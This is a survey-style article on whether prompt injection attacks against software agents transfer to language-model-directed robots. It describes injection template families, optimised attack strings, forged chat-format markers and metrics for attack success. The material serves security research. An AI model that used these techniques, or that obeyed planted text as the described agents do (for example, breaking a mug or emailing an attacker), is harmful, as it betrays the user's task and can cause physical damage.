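# Transferability of Prompt Injection Attacks to Embodied AI Agents

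## Prompt injection and robots directed by language models

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. The attacker puts text into the model's input, and the model treats it as an instruction even though the attacker has no authority to give one. In the familiar cases, the damage is digital. For example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that makes the screening tool pass the application, or an email makes an assistant send private files to a stranger. Engineers now also let language models direct robots, drones and vehicles. The literature calls these machines embodied agents, and also uses the term for agents with simulated bodies. Most well-known injections were written to attack chatbots, email assistants and coding tools, so it is an open question how many of them would work on a robot.

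Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide a language model's input into a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data such as web pages, retrieved documents and the outputs of software tools. The model should follow the developer and the user and treat the data as material to work on. But prompt injection is possible because the model receives all three as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and any token can influence what it does next.

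### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker's text is in the channel meant for the user's instructions, while in an indirect injection it is in the data the model processes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, at a time when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker could instead plant text on a web page and wait for somebody else's assistant to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

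Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether it includes attacks through the task instruction. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a target task as an instruction and some data, and defines a prompt injection as a change to the data that makes the application carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. The attacker cannot change the instruction, so this definition excludes direct injection. Robot researchers tend to use a wider definition that includes it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) counts an injection as direct when it reaches the robot inside the task instruction, for example through a compromised task queue or a corrupted software call, and as indirect when it comes from a notice or label in the room whose words end up among the robot's observations. The wider definition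 suits robots because a task may pass through several systems between the person who sets it and the model that plans it.

A robot also has more places where text can get in. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists commands, web pages, documents, QR codes, text in the scene, voice and visual labels. Another survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), describes an attacker on the network between a robot and a remotely hosted model who alters the sensor data and requests sent to the model. The same attacker could alter the commands sent back to the robot, which requires no prompt injection because the model never processes the attacker's words.

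Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked the agent to do, as well as on the wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the request is just part of the content. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. Similarly, a note on a refrigerator door is a legitimate command to a household robot only if the owner told the robot to follow it.

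### Why jailbreaking is a different attack

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model carry out a request that its safety training would have it refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, so the attack only has to overcome the model's refusal. An injection has to divert the model from a task that the rightful user has already set, and the injected request itself can be harmless. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps of one intrusion. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and jailbreaking then removes a limit that would have blocked them.

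The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters here because several of the best-known robot studies test jailbreaks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), discusses BadRobot, which exposed a mismatch between what a model refuses in words and what the robot does; RoboPAIR, which automated the search for prompts that lead to unsafe behaviour; and POEX, which looked for prompts whose output the robot's skills can execute. A high success rate in such a study is poor evidence that a robot will abandon its owner's task because of a stranger's text. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is also poor evidence that it will resist injection, since an injected command such as "put the bread in the bin" would hardly trigger a refusal. Findings about the last step of an attack do carry over by analogy, because both jailbreaks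 and injections have to turn the attacker's words into a command that the machine can execute.

### One household task, step by step

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bread, the lettuce and the tomato in the fridge. Nagaraja and colleagues used this task in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of embodied-agent security, write the general loop as follows:

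(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

The subscript t counts the steps. For the kitchen robot, the symbols stand for these things:

- **u** is the user's request.
- **mₜ** is whatever the system remembers or has looked up, such as the fact that it has already moved the lettuce.
- **oₜ** is the raw observation, here a camera image.
- **sₜ** is the world state, a structured summary: bread on the counter, fridge closed, gripper empty.
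- **hₜ** is the model's internal reasoning.
- **pₜ** is the plan, for instance to pick up the bread, open the fridge and put the bread inside.
- **aₜ** is an executable command, such as a call to the robot's pick-up function.
- **rₜ₊₁** is the state of the robot after the movement, with the bread now in the gripper.
- **xₜ₊₁** is the new state of the kitchen.

The camera then takes a new image, oₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again. If the bread slipped, the next plan has to be adjusted for that.

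Nagaraja and colleagues attacked LLaMAR, a system that divides this work among several language-model modules. A Planner breaks the request into subtasks. An Actor proposes the next action in ordinary language, and a smaller language component maps the proposal onto one of the simulator's commands. A Verifier judges whether a subtask is complete. All three modules read the same prompt, so one planted sentence reaches each of them. The researchers gave every run 30 steps, and a separate program that uses no language model checked the simulator's records to see what had actually happened.

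Injected text can enter this loop at different points. A corrupted task changes u, and a poisoned memory changes mₜ. A printed notice enters through oₜ. Liu and colleagues distinguish such a notice from distorted pixels that make the robot see something that is not there. Distorted pixels attack perception, but when the robot reads a notice correctly, the fault lies in giving its words authority. LLaMAR has no text recognition, so Nagaraja and colleagues simulated the notice by adding its words to the list of observations. They regard their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the text.

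An attacker can also directly alter sₜ, the planner's description of the world. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) reports attacks that plant text in this description and leave the user's request unchanged. The simulated agents then produced coherent plans for the wrong object and completed them. The planted text does not have to resemble an instruction, so the attack is a borderline case of prompt injection.

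### Three ways to put a model in charge of a robot

How much of the loop the language model controls depends on the design.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, in which a language model chooses from a list of skills the robot has already learned. They proposed 551 skills for a kitchen robot, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the system multiplies two probabilities. The language model estimates how likely the description is to be the right next step for the user's instruction, and a second model, trained on the robot's own attempts, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current state. The robot executes the skill with the highest product, the system adds that skill to the language model's prompt, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. An injected sentence could raise the first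 probability for a skill the attacker wants, but it can't change the second. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" scores badly regardless of the injected text. The robot also can't carry out a request for which it has no skill.

A vision-language navigation agent follows directions through a building by combining language with visual input. In *NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023), the language model receives no images. The system captures 24 views at each position, a captioning model turns them into text, and GPT-3.5 condenses the three captions for each of eight directions into one sentence. An object detector adds items within three metres. GPT-3.5 also shortens the record of earlier observations to fit the prompt. The language model, which is instructed not to invent identifiers, then writes out its reasoning and picks the identifier of one neighbouring position on a fixed map.

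That pipeline loses a lot of detail, which Zhou and colleagues identified as NavGPT's main bottleneck. It would presumably filter injections too, since the words on a sign reach the model only if the captioning step includes them. Later designs gave the language model visual input directly. *NavGPT-2* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also added a separate network for choosing movements. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested a mobile robot directed by GPT-4o. The model receives a camera image, a map from a laser distance sensor, the operator's instruction and the result of the last command, and it must answer in a fixed data format. A safety check outside the model compares the commanded distance with the measured distance to obstacles, and requests a new command if the two conflict. The injections in that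 study came through the field for the operator's instruction.

A **vision-language-action model (VLA)** maps images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Its output may be action tokens, continuous control values or short chunks of movement. Liu and colleagues note that sₜ, hₜ and pₜ, in the notation above, may not appear anywhere outside the model. If they don't, a defender has no written plan to check before the robot moves. Attackers are also limited, because a model that outputs only movements can't produce a particular sentence or call an email tool when an injection asks it to.

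### Template families and optimised strings

Researchers rarely invent a new injection for every experiment. They reuse a handful of wordings and change only the attacker's goal. The benchmark by Liu, Jia and their co-authors set out the families that most later studies borrow:

| Family | What the text tries to do |
|---|---|
| Naive | Place the attacker's request after the legitimate data, with no disguise, and rely on the model to follow the latest instruction it meets. |
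| Escape characters | Put line breaks or tabs before the request, so that a new section seems to begin. |
| Context ignoring | Tell the model outright to disregard what came before. |
| Combined | Stack the separators and the ignoring text with a pretended answer to the user's task. |

The fake answer used in the combined attack is also a separate family of attack, called fake completion. It is meant to make the original task look finished, so that the injected request seems to be the next task. An attacker who knows the original task can write a plausible answer, but the benchmark used a generic one. The 2023 tests covered seven text-processing tasks, including spam detection and summarising. The combined attack was the most effective on average, and the naive attack was the least effective.

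These attack families are still in use. *BASIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses naive, escape and combined templates as standard non-adaptive attacks, meaning attacks not revised to get round the defence under test. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, ran all four families in the table against navigation agents as a baseline for their own method. Each template attacks the boundary between data and instructions and contains nothing about the target's skills, map or command format, which hardly matters when the target is a spam filter.

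A program finds optimised attack strings by search. It tries a wording, scores the target's response, changes the text and repeats. The GCG method does this with access to the model's internals, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. The resulting string may be readable prose or seemingly meaningless characters, and it is fitted to the scoring criterion used in the search.

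### Four kinds of transfer

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was made for, though definitions of success vary between studies. The two systems can differ in at least four ways, and evidence that attacks transfer across one kind of difference is only weak evidence that they transfer across the others.

In transfer **between models**, the agent stays the same but a different language model runs it. Liu and colleagues optimised the PINA attack on NavGPT with GPT-3.5 as the surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker can practise on. They then tried the attack on NavGPT with GPT-4.

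In transfer between tasks, the attacker's text stays the same while the user's task changes. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this with two tasks where the robot had to carry things to the fridge and one where it had to slice food. One of their injected goals was to break a mug and an egg. The mug was part of one carrying task and the egg was part of the slicing task, so the same injection could ruin the user's task in one run and only interrupt it in another.

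When an attack is transferred from a software agent to a robot, the inputs change from documents and web pages to camera images and world states. The action vocabulary, the set of commands the agent can execute, changes too. The PINA baselines test this kind of transfer, since their four template families came from work on text applications.

The cleanest way to test whether attacks transfer from simulation to physical robots is to hold everything else fixed. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, in simulation and then on physical robots with the same model checkpoints, prompt templates and action interfaces, running 60 trials per model in each condition across three families of tasks. Hazardous outcomes remained elevated in the trap scenes and stayed near zero in matched scenes without a working trap. But the attack alters the scene and contains no injected instruction, so the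 study shows how to run the comparison while providing little evidence on whether prompt injections transfer. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* comes closer to testing this. In its physical test, a humanoid robot left its route midway after an attack on its world state. However, the robot supplied no images to the planner. The experimenters wrote the world state by hand from the real scene, so they did not test the step from camera to text.

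Many experiments change several of these things at once. When Liu and colleagues moved PINA from NavGPT's indoor routes to an outdoor drone agent, the environment, the task and the agent's design all changed. Success after such changes suggests that the attack does not depend on the details of one system. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because any of the changes could have caused it.

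## What counts as a successful attack, and how transfer is measured

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that meet a study's criterion for success. For a chatbot, researchers usually check whether the reply complies with the attacker. A robot has to turn the reply into a plan, a command and a movement. Researchers have measured success at different stages of this process, so two papers that report the same ASR may have counted different events.

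### Six criteria for the same runs

Suppose an injected sentence tells the kitchen robot from the previous section to break a mug while it is putting the bread, the lettuce and the tomato in the fridge. Four invented runs might go like this:

- In run A, the model agrees to break the mug and adds this to the plan, but then writes a command that the robot doesn't have. The robot puts the groceries away.
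- In run B, the robot reaches for the mug, which is too far back on the shelf. It keeps trying until its steps run out, and the tomato stays on the counter.
- In run C, the robot breaks the mug and then puts the groceries away.
- In run D, the model ignores the sentence. The robot drops the lettuce behind the counter and can't finish the task.

| Criterion of success | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | ASR |
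|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text complies | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| The plan contains the attacker's goal | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| The model issues a valid command for it | no | yes | yes | no | 50% |
| The robot attempts it | no | yes | yes | no | 50% |
| The mug breaks | no | no | yes | no | 25% |
| The user's task fails | no | yes | no | yes | 50% |

Counting attempts gives an attack success rate of 50% (runs B and C), and so does counting failed tasks (runs B and D), even though the injection had no effect in run D.

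Published studies also define success differently. In the PINA study, Liu and colleagues counted mission failures, using a threshold of five standard deviations in a route score called SPL. The BadRobot jailbreak study reported its own metric, Manipulate Success Rate.

Some researchers choose an early criterion on purpose. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted injections in copies of six popular websites and counted a success as soon as the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. They argued that an agent that starts a long malicious task and doesn't finish may have refused or may be incapable, and that counting a single click avoids this ambiguity. They also argued that the click is what matters for security, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads on the next page. The second argument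 is weaker for a robot, because turning towards the mug doesn't take it into an environment the attacker controls, and it may still fail to break anything.

### The case against judging by text

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of embodied-agent security, argue that a harmful reply or a bypassed refusal is too little to count as success against a robot. They list four further stages: the model accepts the malicious intent, the plan deviates, the system generates an executable action, and something physical happens. For N test tasks, they define one rate for planning and one for execution:

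P-ASR = (runs whose plan satisfies the attacker's goal) / N

E-ASR = (runs whose final physical state satisfies the attacker's goal) / N

In the four kitchen runs, P-ASR is 75% and E-ASR is 25%. The survey calls E-ASR divided by P-ASR a coarse transfer ratio, though "transfer" here means that an attack carries over from plan to execution within one system. The ratio is coarse partly because a robot can fulfill the attacker's goal without planning to, for instance by knocking the mug over with its elbow.

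*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) measured refusal, planning and execution separately. It gave simulated household robots hazardous orders directly, so it tested obedience to a harmful user, not prompt injection. GPT-4 judged whether the agent refused and whether it produced a complete, coherent plan, and the study tested execution in the AI2-THOR simulator. When the orders told the robot to damage itself, an agent using Qwen2.5 planned 84.89% of them and executed 14.89%, so counting plans as successful attacks would give a rate more than five times as high as counting executions.

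A low execution rate doesn't show that an agent is cautious. An agent run by the GLM-4V model executed only 4.67% of orders to damage its surroundings, but it executed the same share of harmless chores, even though it had planned 92% of them. Qwen2.5 carried out 63.82% of the harmless chores, so its drop on orders to damage itself needs another explanation. The simulator may not have supported some of those actions.

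The choice of criterion can even reverse a conclusion. AGENTSAFE also rewrote the hazardous orders with six jailbreak methods. On average, GLM-4V's refusals of self-damaging orders fell from 33.33% to 14.64%, but its valid plans also fell, from 41.11% to 10.67%, and its completed actions fell from 6.22% to 1.76%. The jailbreaks therefore look successful if measured by refusals, but counterproductive if measured by valid plans or completed actions. Presumably, many replies were neither a refusal nor a usable plan.

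The survey recommends that an evaluation of attacks on embodied agents report at least seven things:

- clean utility, meaning how well the agent does its tasks when nobody attacks it
- ASR at each stage, from accepting the intent to the final physical state
- stealthiness, such as how natural the trigger looks and how often a detector catches it
- transfer to other models, scenes and robots, and from simulation to physical machines
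- persistence, for example through later updates to the agent's memory
- physical realisability under changes in distance, lighting, viewpoint and sensor noise
- cost and access, including the number of queries and the privileges the attacker needs

### Hijacking and disruption

An attack hijacks a robot when it makes the robot do something specific that the attacker chose. It disrupts the robot when it makes the user's task fail. In the kitchen runs, the attack in run C hijacked the robot without disrupting it, while the attack in run B disrupted the robot and only partly hijacked it.

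Disrupting a task is usually easier than causing a specific outcome, such as breaking a particular mug, because there are more ways to do it. Even irrelevant text might disrupt a task if it fills the prompt and the model loses track of the user's request. To distinguish this from obedience to the attacker, researchers can add a control condition with harmless text of the same length in the same place. If the harmless text causes as many failures as the injection, the failures are not evidence that the model follows injected instructions.

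A success criterion designed to detect hijacking can miss disruption. In experiments by Korgul and colleagues, agents reached the 35-step limit in 639 of 3,780 runs after encountering the injected text. The benchmark counts only clicks as successes, so these runs don't raise its attack success rate. Some of these agents would have got stuck without the injection. Even so, an attacker targeting a delivery robot or a drone with a limited battery may only need it to get stuck.

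### Measuring damage to a route

The simplest measure of a route is navigation error, which researchers used well before prompt injection attacks on robots. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) defines it as the shortest-path distance between the agent's final position and the goal, and counts an episode as a success if the error is below 3 metres. The PINA study uses this definition when describing how the attack scores its candidates, but its evaluation defines navigation error as the largest distance between the actual path and the reference path, which other researchers call maximum deviation. A robot that strayed 20 metres from the reference path but still finished at the goal would have an error of zero under the first definition and 20 metres under the second.

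A final distance doesn't show how the robot got there. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores less the longer the detour. The robot must signal that it has finished, so it gets no credit for passing the goal by accident. Anderson and colleagues recommended a success distance of twice the robot's width, which was 0.4 metres in some of their scenarios. A robot that stops 2 metres from the goal would fail by that standard but pass under the 3-metre rule.

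Success weighted by path length (SPL) combines failures and detours in one score. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half its episodes by the best route, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If an attack lowers SPL from 1 to 0.5, readers can't tell from the score alone whether it made half the episodes fail or doubled the distance travelled in all of them.

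Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) compares the whole route with a reference route. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, pair the points of the two routes in order, allow one point to have several partners, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. That total is DTW. They then convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

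nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| · d))

|R| is the number of points on the reference route and d is the success distance. In their tests, nine people ranked simulated routes by how well a robot had followed an instruction, and nDTW agreed with the rankings better than six rival measures did. A stricter version, SDTW, sets the score to zero if the robot doesn't reach the goal.

The following invented cases show how the measures can give different results. A robot is supposed to drive 10 metres down a straight corridor, the system records its position every 2 metres, and the success distance is 3 metres.

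| What the injection makes the robot do | Navigation error | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 4 metres | 6 m | 0 | 0.51 |
| Leave the route for 4 metres, return and arrive | 0 m | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Turn on the spot for a minute, then arrive | 0 m | 1 | 1 |
| Drive 10 metres the wrong way | 20 m | 0 | 0.04 |

For the early stop, the three reference points the robot never reached lie 2, 4 and 6 metres from its final position, so DTW is 12 and nDTW is exp(−12 / (6 × 3)), or 0.51.

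None of the three measures captures the minute the robot spends turning. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises SPL for this, because pausing and pivoting take time without lengthening the path. Evaluating an attack that only delays a robot therefore requires a measure of time.

The scores are the same whether a robot going the wrong way is lost or heading to a room the attacker chose, because they are all based on the user's goal. To measure hijacking, researchers would also have to compute the robot's distance to the attacker's destination. Oracle success shows whether the robot ever came near the user's goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) counts an episode as an oracle success if the robot enters the success radius at any moment. If an attack lowers ordinary success but leaves oracle success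 unchanged, it has probably affected the robot's decision to stop, not its route-finding.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against using success weighted by path length (SPL) to compare datasets whose best routes differ greatly in length, because a small deviation lowers the score much more on a short route than on a long one. An attack could therefore seem weaker when researchers move it from an apartment to a city block, simply because the routes are longer.

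### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the measurements must be accurate. The paper discusses jailbreaks, but both conditions apply to any measurement of transfer.

Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison in which GCG, the optimisation method described in the previous section, had an ASR of 31% against a Llama 2 chat model and a rival method had 89%. The experimenters scored one output per prompt for GCG, but for the rival they drew 392 outputs per prompt and scored the most promising one. If a prompt works only once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful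 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes outputs highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply complied.

A robot can give an attack many tries in a single run, because a sign that stays in view enters the prompt each time the robot takes a picture. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of diverting the robot, 30 readings would divert it in 79% of runs. A chatbot that reads the same sentence once would have an attack success rate of 5%. Real readings aren't independent, but a rate per run and a rate per reading are still different quantities.

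Measurement error matters for the second condition. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected result is:

measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, but measures rates of 46% and 60%. These rates would result if the judge recognised 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. When one study uses a language model to judge chatbot replies and another reads the state of a mug from a simulator, part of the difference between their attack success rates may come from how success was judged.

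### Two measures of transfer

Suppose researchers try the same N attacks on a source system and a target system. Let a be the number that succeed on the source, b the number that succeed on the target, and c the number that succeed on both. There are two common ways to express transfer:

ratio of success rates = (b/N) / (a/N) = b/a

share of source successes that carry over = c/a

The ratio can be calculated from two published ASRs, but the share requires a record of every attack. The share can't be larger than the ratio, because c can't exceed b. The difference comes from attacks that failed on the source but succeeded on the target.

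The ratio of the two systems' attack success rates and the share of successful attacks that transfer differ most when the systems are vulnerable to different attacks. If 8 of 16 attacks work on a web agent and the other 8 work on a robot, the ratio is 1 and the share is 0. The robot is as vulnerable overall as the web agent, but an attacker who kept only the injections that worked on the web agent would fail against the robot.

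Korgul and colleagues measured transfer as the share of successful attacks on one model that also worked on another. Their counts can also be used to calculate the ratio of the two models' attack success rates. Each model faced the same 630 combinations of task and injection, of which 80 (13%) succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 (43%) against DeepSeek-R1. Of the 80 that succeeded against GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 make up 26.0% of the 273 successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, which is the share in the other direction. The ratio, which divides the target's success rate by the source's, is 3.4 from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 0.29 in reverse.

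The ratio is 3.4 because DeepSeek-R1 is easier to attack, not because the attacks improved on the way. This also affects the share. Since 43% of all the attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, a random selection of attacks would have had a share of about 43%. The actual share was 88.8%, and in the reverse direction it was 26.0%, compared with 13% for a random selection. Both shares are about twice what a random selection would give. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks which break the most robust model tend to break weaker ones, and the overlap of 71 out of 80 supports this. But the asymmetry between the two directions follows from the different success rates, and would appear even if the overlap were random.

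The share suits an attacker who wants to reuse a few working injections, while the ratio is better for judging whether a whole family of templates becomes less effective on robots. If researchers carry over only the attacks that worked on the source, the ASR they measure on the target is already the share. Dividing it by the source ASR would exaggerate transfer. For example, if both were 50%, the result would be 100%.

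Both measures also require the same success criterion for the source and target systems. In the four kitchen runs, the ASR is 75% if success means compliant text and 25% if it means a broken mug. Dividing 25% by 75% gives a ratio of one third, even though nobody moved the attack to another system.

### Robots that fail without an attack

Navigation and household robots often fail on their own. In the PINA study, for example, NavGPT with GPT-3.5 had an SPL of only 14.30 out of 100 before any attack. If researchers count every failed mission as a success for the attacker, they credit the attack with the robot's own mistakes. A simple correction uses the failure rate in clean runs, meaning runs without an attack:

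net effect = (attacked failure − clean failure) / (1 − clean failure)

Suppose a robot fails 60% of its missions without an attack and 80% under attack. The uncorrected ASR is 80%, and the net effect is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 50%. Out of 100 missions, the robot would have completed 40, and the attack spoiled 20 of those, assuming it never rescues a mission that would otherwise have failed. The formula is equivalent to 1 − (success rate under attack / success rate without an attack), so it gives the fraction by which the attack reduced the robot's success rate.

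That second form has an advantage when the scoring is faulty. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes episodes in which an agent found the object but the benchmark recorded a failure. In one, the agent found a television that was missing from the benchmark's labels. In another, it approached a sink from a side where the benchmark had marked no valid viewing positions. If such errors remove the same proportion of successes from clean and attacked runs, they cancel out in the net effect but shrink the simple difference between the two failure rates.

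Liu and colleagues recommend in their survey that researchers test every family of attacks on the same set of tasks, all of which the agent completes when unattacked. This excludes tasks the agent can't do, but some failures will still be due to chance. If a robot has a 40% chance of completing any given mission, it will fail 60% of the time when it repeats missions it has already completed, even without an attack. Researchers therefore need to repeat the clean runs on the selected tasks and correct the attack results for the failure rate they find.

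For hijacking, the bias is often in the opposite direction, because a weak agent may be unable to do what the attacker asks, which lowers the ASR. In the web-agent tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest ASR of the six models, at 17%, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5 had an ASR of 13% and completed 89% of its ordinary tasks, which is much better evidence of resistance. Clean runs help here too, because they show how often the attacker's goal is met by accident.

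### How much sixteen trials can show

Robot experiments are slow, and an ASR may rest on a small number of runs. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Unlike the simpler textbook interval, this one never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it works reasonably well for small samples.

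Suppose one attack succeeds in 12 of 16 trials (75%) and another in 8 of 16 (50%). The Wilson intervals are about 51–90% and 28–72%, which overlap considerably. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so the difference is worth testing directly. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.27, meaning that two equally effective attacks would produce a gap at least this large in roughly a quarter of such experiments. With the same success rates over 100 trials each, the intervals would be about 66–82% and 40–60%, which don't overlap.

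Transfer measures are even less certain because they combine two uncertain numbers. If the 12 successes came from the source and the 8 from the target, the ratio would be 0.67. Dividing the extremes of the two intervals gives a crude range of 0.3 to 1.4, which includes both a severe loss of effectiveness and no loss. The share of source successes that carry over has a denominator of only 12. If 8 carried over, the Wilson interval for the share would be about 39–86%.

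These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Sixteen runs of the same task in the same kitchen may all succeed or fail for the same reason, such as a mug that is always within reach. In that case, they provide less information than sixteen runs in different kitchens.

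## How far injections carry over between software agents

Injections also tend to succeed less often when attackers move them from one software agent to another. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on an email assistant and 35% of the time on a robot. The robot's body might explain the drop, unless the attack also falls to 35% on a coding assistant. Experiments that move attacks between software agents show how large a drop to expect without a robot.

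### From an email assistant to a coding agent

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The participants wrote emails to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address while it was answering its user's question. They knew which defences they faced, and they produced 208,095 distinct attacks. The researchers later tried attacks from the contest on GPT-4o, both in the original assistant and in altered settings:

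| Setting | Attack text | ASR on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | unchanged | 58% |
| Coding agent | unchanged | 37% |
| Goal changed to uploading a file | rewritten by a language model | 28% |
| Goal changed to deleting calendar entries | rewritten by a language model | 45% |

For the coding agent, the researchers changed the system prompt, the surrounding content and the tools. They put the emails in a data file, and the user asked for the topics and patterns in it. The attacks kept about 64% of their success rate. However, the coding agent still had a tool for sending email, so it could do what the attacker asked. A kitchen robot has no such tool, so moving the same attacks to one would be a much bigger change.

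The results for uploading files and deleting calendar entries measure how well an attack works after it is rewritten, not whether the same text still works. They differ by 17 percentage points, while moving to the coding agent caused a 21-point drop. The attacker's goal may therefore matter almost as much as the agent's setting.

Even the 58% success rate on GPT-4o includes some transfer, because the participants had attacked two other models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. The replayed attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini, about 23% on GPT-5, and 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 lowered the success rate by about 35 points, more than replacing the email assistant with a coding agent did. A change in the set-up may explain part of that drop, because the researchers passed the emails to GPT-5 as tool output, which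 should have less authority than a user's message.

Software agents also have to turn an injected request into a correct command. In the first phase of the contest, about 7,200 emails escaped detection and made the assistant call its email tool. Only about 3,000 of them led to a call with the right address and text.

An injection's success also depends on the user's task. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording in some of their web injections so that the text mentioned what the user had asked for. Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample, but *SkillJect* (2026) reports a similar effect with malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. The same skill succeeded less often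 when the user's instruction changed.

### Attacks fitted to one model's chat format

Some attacks depend on the model more than on the task. Before a conversation reaches a language model, software wraps each message in markers that show whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Each model family has its own markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) forged these markers inside tool outputs so that planted text looked like a message from the developer or the user.

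They then attacked each model with its own format and with other models' formats. The table gives the ASR for two of the models on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools.

| Format of the injection | GLM-4.5 as target | Kimi-K2 as target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | **57.2%** | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | **67.3%** |
| Qwen-3 | 0.2% | 53.7% |
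| Llama-4 | 0.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.1% | 24.2% |
| Grok-2 | 0.1% | 14.7% |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 13.9% |

GLM-4.5 followed almost no injections except those written in its own format. Kimi-K2 was also vulnerable to several foreign formats, especially Qwen-3's, which closely resembles its own. In a numerical comparison of the formats, attacks transferred better the more similar the injection's format was to the target model's own. The wrong format can even make an attack less effective than plain text. Llama-4 followed 50.1% of plain-text injections but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's format.

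An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can wrap the injection in several formats at once, which beat plain text on all three models tested. With a single format, though, an attack's success rate could fall from 67.3% to 0.0% just because the second agent runs on a different model. If the second agent were a robot, an experimenter could easily mistake this drop for an effect of embodiment.

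### Attacks that beat robust models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

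Those rates include every failed draft, which makes them look low. But the participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack.

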